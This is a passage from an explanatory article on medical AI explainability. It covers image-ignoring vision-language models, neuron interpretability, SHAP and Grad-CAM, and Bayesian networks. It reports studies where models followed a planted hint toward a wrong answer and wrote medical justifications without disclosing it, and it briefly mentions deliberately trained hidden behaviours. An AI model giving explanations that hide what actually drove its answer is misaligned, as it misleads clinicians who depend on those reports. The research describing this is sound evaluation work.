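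*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers depend on the X-ray by keeping each question fixed and swapping in another patient's X-ray. The test covered six systems that received X-rays, all with published weights. When the new patient differed on the finding in question, a perfect reader would change every correct answer, but four of the systems changed only 48% to 60% of theirs. When the new patient had the same label, a perfect reader would change none, but these four changed 18% to 26%. A fifth system, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed about 15% of its answers when the finding differed and 14% when it was the same, so its answers hardly depended on the finding. The sixth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question.

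The four systems that did use the X-ray relied on it more for some findings than for others. When the finding changed, they changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed less than 6%. A hospital that had confirmed its model reads X-rays for pneumonia could not assume the same for atelectasis. The model's confidence would not help either, because Lotfinia and colleagues found that confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that radiologists had marked.

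More capable models still make this kind of error. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested nine frontier models on images from which the researchers had erased the lesion in question. The models correctly answered 83% to 89% of the questions that could be answered from the image, but they reported the erased lesion as present in 41% of images (Gemini 4 Argon, the best on this measure) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The error is not inevitable in a network of this kind, since a smaller model, MedScope-4B, was about as accurate on the answerable questions and its scores imply that it reported an erased lesion in only about 9% of images.

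Current models can also do well when a task depends on comparing images. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed strongly at judging whether two scans of a patient, such as an MRI and a PET scan, lined up. However, GPT-6 Astra reliably detected only large misalignments when the scans were displayed in one particular way and it was given no worked examples.

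Questioning a multimodal model's answer may not show a doctor whether the answer is based on the image. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested a frontier model on 60 image-based questions from the Italian state examination for physicians. When the image was replaced with a blank rectangle, the model pointed out the blank image in 35 cases but still gave a confident answer in 29 of those. When told that three specialists favoured a different answer, it abandoned 94% of its answers with the real image and 98% with the blank one. When only asked whether it was sure and told to reconsider, it abandoned 63% with the real image and 52% with the blank one.

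### Attempts to read a network's units

All these experiments infer a network's reasons from its behaviour, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read them from its internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list of learned features. In the two-unit example, it would ideally learn one feature for each finding and translate (−0.5, 0.87) as "infection, strength 1".

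Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues applied this idea to a chest X-ray network in 2024. They used a language model to describe each feature in radiological terms, based on the reports that accompanied the images, and then assembled new reports from the descriptions of the features active in each X-ray. These reports were competitive with those of specialised report-writing models on some measures. This suggests that at least some of the features such a network learns correspond to things radiologists have names for.

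A feature with a sensible name can still mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found "brain activity" with the standard analysis of the time. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives before believing it.

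Some researchers now doubt that networks are as tangled as the idea of superposition implies. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual units, or neurons, are mostly understandable as they are. Researchers had taken one famous neuron in an image network, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. Cammarata also retrained that network with more modern connections between its layers, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In a language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have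 one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give about as sparse a breakdown of a language model's activity as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once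 about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

Critics think the optimists have shown less than this suggests. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 language models need at each step to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose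 about twentyfold. A larger model can therefore have many more neurons to interpret, even if each one becomes easier to interpret.

### What a hospital could check

Apart from the chest X-ray study, this research concerns general-purpose models, and nobody yet knows whether it carries over to medical ones. If it does, an engineer at a hospital that uses a model with published weights could test whether the model relies on side markers. The engineer could look for neurons that respond to the markers, switch those neurons off and see whether the predicted probability of pneumonia falls. This would test one suspected shortcut directly, without relying on how plausible an explanation looks.

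Specialists may also find faults they did not suspect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. However, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. Even so, the claim that nobody can check a large network's reasons by looking inside is already too strong, and it may soon become harder to defend.

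The claim about clinicians is better supported. If a network used just 300 neurons in each of 40 layers, a full account of one step of one prediction would have 12,000 entries, plus the connections between them. A doctor with a patient waiting would need a summary, and somebody would have to show that it was faithful. Hospitals probably shouldn't expect a complete account soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted over the past year from trying to understand networks fully towards safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

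Race would be particularly hard to find in a network's neurons. People usually label a neuron by examining the inputs that activate it most and working out what they have in common. If a neuron responded to whatever distinguishes the X-rays of Black patients, a radiologist could study those X-rays at length without seeing the pattern. An engineer would have to compare the neuron's activity with each patient's recorded race, which requires having the records and thinking to check them.

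## Explanations added after the prediction

A clinician who cannot read a network's weights can still get a post hoc explanation of its prediction. Separate software can show how much each input mattered, as a chart or as a heat map over a scan, and a language model can write out reasons for its own answer. If such explanations were faithful and detailed enough, clinicians could check why a large deep network made a prediction, and the argument for graphs would lose one of its premises.

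### Dividing a risk among the inputs

Suppose a clinic has a model of lung cancer risk that its doctors can use but not open. (It is in fact a small Bayesian network, but they see only its outputs.) They try every combination of two findings:

| What the doctors enter | Risk of lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Recent travel to Asia | 5.5% |
| Abnormal X-ray | 48.9% |
| Abnormal X-ray and recent travel to Asia | 37.1% |

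A patient has both findings, and the doctors want to know how much each contributed to the 37.1% risk. If they enter the X-ray first, it raises the risk by 43.4 percentage points, and the travel then lowers it by 11.8. If they enter the travel first, the risk doesn't change, and the X-ray then adds 31.6.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over all possible orders. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

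φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when input *i* joins them. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always ½:

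X-ray: ½ × 43.4 + ½ × 31.6 = +37.5 points

Travel: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−11.8) = −5.9 points

The two shares add up to 31.6 points, the difference between the patient's 37.1% risk and the starting risk of 5.5%. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, notes that Shapley values are the only shares that always add up this way and meet three other conditions. One of these is symmetry, meaning that two inputs get equal shares if they always make the same difference.

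A SHAP chart would show a long bar for the X-ray and a short bar in the opposite direction for the travel. The long bar makes sense, but the chart does not explain why a trip to Asia would protect anyone from lung cancer. Doctors who saw only the chart might guess that people who travel are healthier than average. They would not see the evidence against this in the table, where travel alone leaves the risk at 5.5%. The chart gives only the average of −5.9 points, which is not the effect of travel in either order. Even the whole table shows only that travel lowers the risk when the X-ray is abnormal. The model may have picked up a quirk in its data or something true about patients, and neither the chart nor the table shows which.

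The shares in this example are exact, and so faithful to the model, but they have other problems. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, point out that SHAP and similar methods highlight influential inputs without revealing what associations the model has learned. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may also mistake a share for a causal effect. This mistake is more tempting when the input is a blood value that a doctor can change than when it is a flight to Asia.

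Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP usually has to estimate each input's share of the prediction or take shortcuts. Many models also cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients. It may then combine one patient's pregnancy with another's age of 80, and the model's prediction for this impossible combination will affect the shares calculated for the patient being explained.

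### How software colours an image

The simplest heat maps use gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. In the earlier unit with weights 0.5 and −1, inputs of 4 and 1 give gradients of 0.5 and −1, so the second input gets the stronger colour. Inputs of 1 and 4 give an output of zero, which a slight change to either input doesn't alter. Both gradients are therefore zero and neither input gets any colour, even though the large second input kept the output at zero.

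Other methods modify this idea. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which helps when a score has levelled off. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network.

Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, works on a late layer that still preserves the rough layout of the image. This layer consists of coarse grids, each recording where one learned feature appears and how strongly. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to the numbers in that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the result over the image as a heatmap, which does not identify what the features are. If two features have strengths of 3 and 1 at some spot, and weights of 0.5 and −1, the heat there is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5.

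### The randomisation test

For years, researchers often chose between these methods by how sensible the heat maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether such a map, known as a saliency map, depends on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, from the top layer down. In the other, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. This network could memorise the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests.

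Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were soon unrelated to those in the original map, but the outline of the object (a bird, in one example) remained visible, so a person could have mistaken the map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines and has no training, and its output closely resembled some of the heat maps.

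*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified these results, finding that the outcome of the test depends on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation also passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure may therefore reflect the test images as well as the method. A pass shows only that the map depends on what the network has learned, and a radiologist also needs to know whether the map helps tell right predictions from wrong ones.

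### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and ran them on new X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings the networks reported were false positives.

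Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both networks. Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, rather than the shoulders or the edge of the image, and tested whether maps were more concentrated for correct findings than for false ones. At the training hospital, this measure distinguished correct from false findings little or no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score lay above the threshold for reporting a finding, did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66.

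In Hanoi, where 56.6% of one network's reported findings were wrong, the concentration of its maps helped somewhat to distinguish correct findings from wrong ones (AUC 0.62). Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps would have lowered the share of wrong findings to 50.3%, but keeping the half with the highest confidence would have lowered it to 42.1%. At the training hospital, keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have slightly raised the share of wrong findings, so a hospital could not have known in advance whether selecting findings this way would reduce errors or increase them.

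Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, since a radiologist might also notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung. The maps were poor at pointing to the right part too. On a set of findings that radiologists had outlined, the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. When other radiologists marked a single point for the same findings, the point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues add that for networks with one common type of final layer, this kind of map only rearranges the score across the image, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

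Heat maps for vision-language models usually show attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each patch of the image as it produces its answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared attention with a more direct measure of each patch's importance. The researchers divided each X-ray into 256 patches, greyed out one patch at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. In three versions of MedGemma, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. In both sets, a doctor could learn almost nothing from the attention map about which patches the answer depended on.

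LLaVA-RAD, another model in the study, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without any image. Its heat maps were meant to explain how it used the X-rays, which had little effect on its answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps overlapped with radiologists' outlines more than expected by chance. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because one of the classifiers placed only about 21% of its heat inside the outlines, roughly the same as the best of the vision-language maps. The comparison with greyed-out patches is stronger evidence.

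Heat maps have nevertheless exposed faults. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a program called ReX that highlights the parts of a brain scan responsible for a network's output. For one scan, the highlighted area matched the tumour well. For another, the network was again correct, but ReX highlighted the patient's eyeball. That one map would be very useful to someone checking the network for faults. The fault was easy to spot because an eyeball is obviously the wrong place. If the network had relied on some harmless feature next to the tumour, the map might have looked fine.

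### When methods disagree

Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction even if both work perfectly. LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, makes altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's prediction for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies that resemble the real patient counting for more. In the lung cancer example, suppose the patient's actual findings count fully, a copy with one finding removed counts half and a copy with both removed counts a quarter. The best-fitting sum then gives the X-ray 35.5 points and the travel −7.9. A third method might remove one finding at a time from the patient's record.

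| Method | Abnormal X-ray | Travel to Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +37.5 | −5.9 |
| LIME, with these weights | +35.5 | −7.9 |
| Removing one finding at a time | +31.6 | −11.8 |

All of these numbers are correct, but each method measures something slightly different about the same four risks. A doctor who sees only one row won't know how much the choice of method mattered. In this example, every row at least shows the same finding raising the risk and the same finding lowering it. The results can differ more when the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

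da Silva measured them for networks that detect breast cancer cells in images of lymph node tissue. The study applied SHAP, Grad-CAM, a refinement called Grad-CAM++ and two versions of LIME to three networks, then compared the areas that each method highlighted. The measure of overlap, the Dice coefficient, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical areas. The averages for pairs of methods ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. At 0.52, if both methods highlight areas of the same size, nearly half of what one highlights lies outside what the other highlights. da Silva considers the pairs above 0.65 to be in good agreement and suggests that pathologists could put more confidence in regions that at least two methods pick out.

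Grad-CAM++ produced the most plausible maps, but SHAP's were the most faithful. Da Silva judged plausibility by overlap with areas that pathologists had marked as cancer. To judge faithfulness, da Silva replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with the image's average colour and measured how far the predicted probability of cancer fell. The average fall was 0.61 for SHAP, 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.44 for Grad-CAM. SHAP took 14.2 seconds for each small patch of tissue. A slide contains 10,000 to 50,000 patches, so SHAP would take between 39 and 197 hours to explain a whole slide on one processor. Grad-CAM++ would take 10 to 50 minutes.

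These scores have limits. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cautions that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. A network may become less confident because the altered image looks strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Da Silva compared the maps with the pathologists' markings only for patches that the networks had classified correctly, so the comparison doesn't show whether a map looks different when the network is wrong.

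It is also hard to know in advance which methods will agree. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, for one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP broadly agreed on which maps concentrated on the chest, while LIME often differed from both. For the other network, SHAP and LIME agreed, and Grad-CAM differed.

### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a chart. It often writes its reasons before its answer, so they could in principle shape the answer. But the explanation is also an output of the network, and it can be medically correct even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as separate from correctness and completeness, and calls it the clearest gap in current evaluation.

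Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing a stated reason and checking whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 multiple-choice medical exam questions to three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to reason in up to five steps and copy the words from the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out those words, one step at a time, and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

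*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models, most with published weights, on 150 questions. Of the clinical concepts that the models cited, 23.3% changed the answer when removed. In one case, the model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, in a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The answer changed when the heart defect was removed, but not when the mentions of the small jaw and cleft palate were, although the model had listed them as a reason.

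Neither percentage shows that the remaining reasons were false. Suppose a patient has fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white cell count. A surgeon might diagnose appendicitis because of all three findings and make the same diagnosis if any one were missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the stated reasoning matters.

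The same problem complicates one of Bolla and colleagues' results. Removing the concepts a model cited changed its answer less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was incorrect (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but the difficulty of the questions could also explain the difference. Easy questions tend to contain several clues that point to the same answer, so a model will get them right and keep its answer when one clue is removed. A model that is unsure will get more questions wrong and may change its answer whatever the researchers remove.

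Adding a reason to a question gives clearer evidence than removing one, because the researchers then know what influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. The other explanations gave medical arguments for the wrong answer, so a doctor reading them would not have known that it came from the hint.

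Hints this blunt are unusual in hospitals, but weaker ones are common. A referral letter may name a suspected diagnosis, and a model that based its answer on that diagnosis without disclosing it would appear to confirm it. Afolabi and colleagues also describe a 2025 benchmark, MedOmni-45°, that used seven kinds of hint. No model tested combined high accuracy with resistance to misleading hints and disclosure of their influence.

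Not every cue had this effect. When Afolabi and colleagues gave the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models did not start to favour B. Turpin and colleagues got a different result with older models in 2023, so some causes of unfaithful explanations may be fading as models improve.

Asking a second model does not solve the problem. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Some of this gap may come from different wording for the same finding. Even so, a doctor who took two models' agreement as confirmation would often have two quite different arguments for the same answer.

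### "False hope" and the reply

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticized these methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable AI in health care*. Cinà, Röber and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, which answers seven criticisms from the literature. They published a revised version in December 2025.

Cinà and colleagues attribute to Ghassemi and colleagues the criticism that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for deciding about an individual patient. A user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, and so relies on unsupported intuition. Cinà and colleagues accept this for images, because a heat map doesn't show what the network recognised in the highlighted area. They think health records are different because each input has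 a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's body-mass index and glucose level, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense.

This reply only partly succeeds. Clear names do help, because a doctor who knows that a lactate level is misleading can discount an alarm that depends on it. But "recent travel to Asia" is also clear, and its contribution of −5.9 points remained unexplained. A doctor who knows which inputs mattered may still need to know how the model connected them.

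Critics also object that the methods are sometimes wrong and that people can deliberately fool them. Cinà and colleagues answer that every technology fails in some ways and that users can allow for known failures. SHAP, for instance, is easier to fool when it relies on unrealistic combinations of inputs, so its users should avoid these. This is good advice for developers but less useful to a doctor with a single heat map, because the maps in the chest X-ray study did not reliably show which predictions were wrong.

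Critics also say that people misuse explanations, for example by trusting those that confirm what they already believe. Cinà and colleagues compare explanations to p-values, which many researchers misunderstand but few would abolish, and recommend training. They largely concede that there is no objective measure of a good explanation, and call for more experiments and shared benchmarks.

They answer the demand for clinical trials instead of explanations by saying that hospitals can have both. An explanation might even save the cost of a trial by revealing beforehand that a model is clinically implausible. They also reject the comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown, because medicine already requires specialist knowledge for some tools, such as X-ray machines, so that operators can control how the tools fail. They argue that a simple model isn't necessarily less accurate than a complex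 one. The last of the seven criticisms is that explanations may suit developers and auditors but endanger untrained users, and here they agree that different people need different methods.

The revised version is more cautious in several places. Cinà and colleagues called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in 2022 and "a useful tool" in 2025. In the 2025 version they added that an explanation of a model has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. They also advised developers to use a simple, readable model whenever they can, which is close to what supporters of Bayesian networks recommend.

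Afroogh and colleagues, who now include Ghassemi, go further than the false-hope critique in their position paper. They argue that a black box would no longer be one if a second model were completely faithful to it, so every post hoc explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would have experts verify a system's performance instead of trying to explain it afterwards. The argument works against explanations meant to replace the model, but it doesn't rule out partial explanations that are accurate about what they cover, like the shares in the lung cancer example or the map of the eyeball. Such an explanation can show that a network relies on the wrong thing, but one that looks right gives a clinician little reason to believe the prediction.

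## How a Bayesian network links risk factors, diseases and symptoms

Another argument for probabilistic graphs is that clinicians can check how they reach their predictions. The lung cancer model in which a trip to Asia lowered a patient's risk can test this claim. Doctors who saw only the model's outputs could not tell why the travel mattered, but a doctor who can inspect this small Bayesian network can work out the reason with a pocket calculator.

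### The chest clinic

The network comes from a 1988 paper by the statisticians Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter. In its story, patients arrive at a chest clinic short of breath, which may be due to tuberculosis, lung cancer, bronchitis, several of these or none. Højsgaard (2012) reprints the story and the probabilities in *Graphical Independence Networks with the gRain Package for R*. The probabilities are not medical facts because the clinic is fictitious, as noted in *Asia*, a MultiBUGS software example based on the same story.

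The network has eight nodes, each a variable with the values yes and no. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that the probability of lung cancer depends directly on whether the patient smokes. Smoking is called a parent of lung cancer, and lung cancer a child of smoking. The arrows must not form a loop, so following them never leads back to the starting node. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values.

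| Node | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Recent travel to Asia | None | 1% |
| Smoking | None | 50% |
| Tuberculosis | Travel | 5% after travel, otherwise 1% |
| Lung cancer | Smoking | 10% in smokers, otherwise 1% |
| Bronchitis | Smoking | 60% in smokers, otherwise 30% |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | Tuberculosis, lung cancer | 100% with either or both, 0% with neither |
| Abnormal X-ray | Tuberculosis or cancer | 98% if yes, 5% if no |
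| Shortness of breath | Tuberculosis or cancer, bronchitis | 90% with both, 70% with only the first, 80% with only bronchitis, 10% with neither |

The node "tuberculosis or cancer" is a logical OR of the two diseases. In the story, a single X-ray does not show which disease a patient has, so both affect the X-ray result through this node.

The tables determine the probability of every possible patient. For variables *X*₁ to *Xₙ*, the rule is

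P(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*) = P(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*Xₙ* | parents of *Xₙ*)

where the vertical bar means "given". Mathematicians call this a factorisation because it breaks one large probability into small factors. For example, take a smoker who has not been to Asia and has lung cancer, an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath, but neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis. The factors are 0.99 for no travel, 0.5 for smoking, 0.99 for no tuberculosis, 0.1 for lung cancer, 0.4 for no bronchitis, 1 for the logical node, 0.98 for the X-ray and 0.7 for the shortness of breath. Their product is about 0.013, so 1.3% of the clinic's patients fit this description.

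Eight yes-or-no variables can combine in 256 ways, so without the graph someone would have to supply 255 probabilities (the last follows because they add up to 1). The tables contain 18, according to bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection of standard networks. Fewer probabilities are needed because the graph leaves out some arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. For instance, the graph has no arrow from smoking to tuberculosis. A chest physician who thinks smokers catch tuberculosis more often can object to that assumption, and a developer can add the arrow and replace the two numbers in the tuberculosis table with four.

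### Why travel lowers the risk of lung cancer

Before any findings, half of the patients have a 10% risk of lung cancer and half have a 1% risk, which averages 5.5%. For tuberculosis, 1% of patients have a 5% risk and 99% have a 1% risk, which averages 1.04%. Among 10,000 patients whose travel history is unknown, 550 would have lung cancer and 104 would have tuberculosis. Among 10,000 who have recently been to Asia, 500 would have tuberculosis, but still only 550 would have lung cancer, because travel has no effect on cancer. If everyone then had an X-ray, it would be abnormal in 98% of those with either disease and 5% of the rest.

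| Patients with an abnormal X-ray | Travel unknown | Recent travel to Asia |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 539 | 539 |
| With tuberculosis | 102 | 490 |
| With neither | 468 | 449 |
| Total (a few have both diseases) | 1,103 | 1,451 |
| Share with lung cancer | 48.9% | 37.1% |
| Share with tuberculosis | 9.2% | 33.8% |

Both groups include 539 cancer patients with an abnormal X-ray. These patients are a smaller share of the travellers with abnormal X-rays only because tuberculosis causes many more abnormal X-rays among travellers. Travel makes tuberculosis a more likely explanation of the X-ray, which leaves less reason to suspect cancer, but it does not protect against cancer. Explaining away is this fall in the probability of one cause of an observed effect when another cause becomes more likely. Without the X-ray there was nothing to explain, so travel had no effect on the probability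 of cancer.

The same answer comes from Bayes' theorem, which the software uses:

P(cancer | abnormal X-ray) = P(abnormal X-ray | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(abnormal X-ray) = 0.98 × 0.055 / 0.1103 = 48.9%

For a traveller, only the denominator changes, from 0.1103 to 0.1451. If a laboratory test then confirmed tuberculosis, the risk of lung cancer would return to 5.5%, its value before the X-ray. A doctor might well find this too low, and could trace it to two assumptions: that the diseases occur independently and that an X-ray looks the same with either disease.

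*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses this network to describe three directions of reasoning. Predictive reasoning follows the arrows, for example from smoking to the expected X-ray result. Diagnostic reasoning goes against them, from the X-ray to the disease. Inter-causal reasoning goes from one cause to another through a shared effect, such as from tuberculosis to lung cancer.

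Explaining away is the most common kind of inter-causal reasoning, but Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, notes that one cause can also make another more likely. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) works out when each happens. If two causes are independent beforehand, one explains the other away when

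P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | only the first) × P(effect | only the second)

For the X-ray, the left side is 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96, so the condition holds. It fails for causes that work only together. For example, flammable material and a spark together start a fire, which produces smoke. Suppose there is smoke 90% of the time when both are present and 5% of the time otherwise, from other sources. The left side is then 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so finding flammable material after seeing smoke gives more reason to suspect a spark.

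A patient usually has several findings at once. Suppose the traveller with the abnormal X-ray is also short of breath, and the doctor then asks about smoking.

| Answer about smoking | Lung cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Smoker | 57.9% | 29.0% |
| Non-smoker | 12.6% | 63.2% |

Tuberculosis is more than twice as likely in the non-smoker as in the smoker, although no arrow joins smoking and tuberculosis. A doctor who looked only for arrows into tuberculosis would miss this, so doctors need to know something about how information passes through a network to read it correctly.

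### Which facts can affect which

Two variables *A* and *B* are conditionally independent given a third, *C*, if learning *B* gives a doctor who already knows *C* no more information about *A*. In symbols, P(*A*, *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*). Whether this holds depends largely on the directions of the arrows, which can connect three nodes in a row in three ways.

In a serial connection, the arrows run in the same direction, as in travel → tuberculosis → tuberculosis or cancer. Travel affects the expected X-ray result because it affects the probability of tuberculosis. Once the doctor knows whether the patient has tuberculosis, the travel history no longer changes the expected result.

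In a diverging connection, both arrows leave the middle node, as in bronchitis ← smoking → lung cancer. Bronchitis raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5% to 7.0% because patients with bronchitis are more likely to smoke. If the doctor already knows that the patient smokes, the probability is 10% with or without bronchitis.

In a converging connection, both arrows enter the middle node, as in tuberculosis → tuberculosis or cancer ← lung cancer. The two diseases are independent until the doctor learns something about their common effect, either from the middle node itself or from a node further down the arrows, such as the X-ray. This is why smoking lowered the probability of tuberculosis in the example. It made cancer more likely, and cancer explained the X-ray.

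Longer routes combine these connections, and a criterion called d-separation covers them all. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, a paper first presented in 1989, define it with trails, which are routes that may follow arrows in either direction. Let *Z* be the set of nodes whose values the doctor knows. A trail is active if it meets two conditions:

- every node on the trail where two arrows converge is in *Z* or has a descendant in *Z*;
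- every other node on the trail is outside *Z*.

The set *Z* d-separates two groups of nodes if no active trail connects them. The groups are then conditionally independent given *Z*, whatever numbers the tables contain. If an active trail connects them, they are dependent for some tables but perhaps not for the actual ones, so a doctor has to read the tables as well as the arrows. For example, if the lung cancer table gave 5.5% for smokers and non-smokers alike, smoking would make no difference even though the arrow would still be there.

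Geiger and colleagues also show how to find which tables a prediction depends on. They treat the numbers in each table as an extra parent of its node and test whether *Z* d-separates that parent from the variable being predicted. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of arrows and does no arithmetic with the probabilities. For the 37.1% risk of lung cancer, it would rule out the tables for bronchitis and shortness of breath, so a doctor who distrusts those two tables can still accept the prediction. To get comparable information about deep networks, researchers had to swap or erase images and see what changed, and they learned only about the cases they tried.

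The nodes that can matter when everything else is known form the Markov blanket. It consists of a node's parents, its children and its children's other parents, so that

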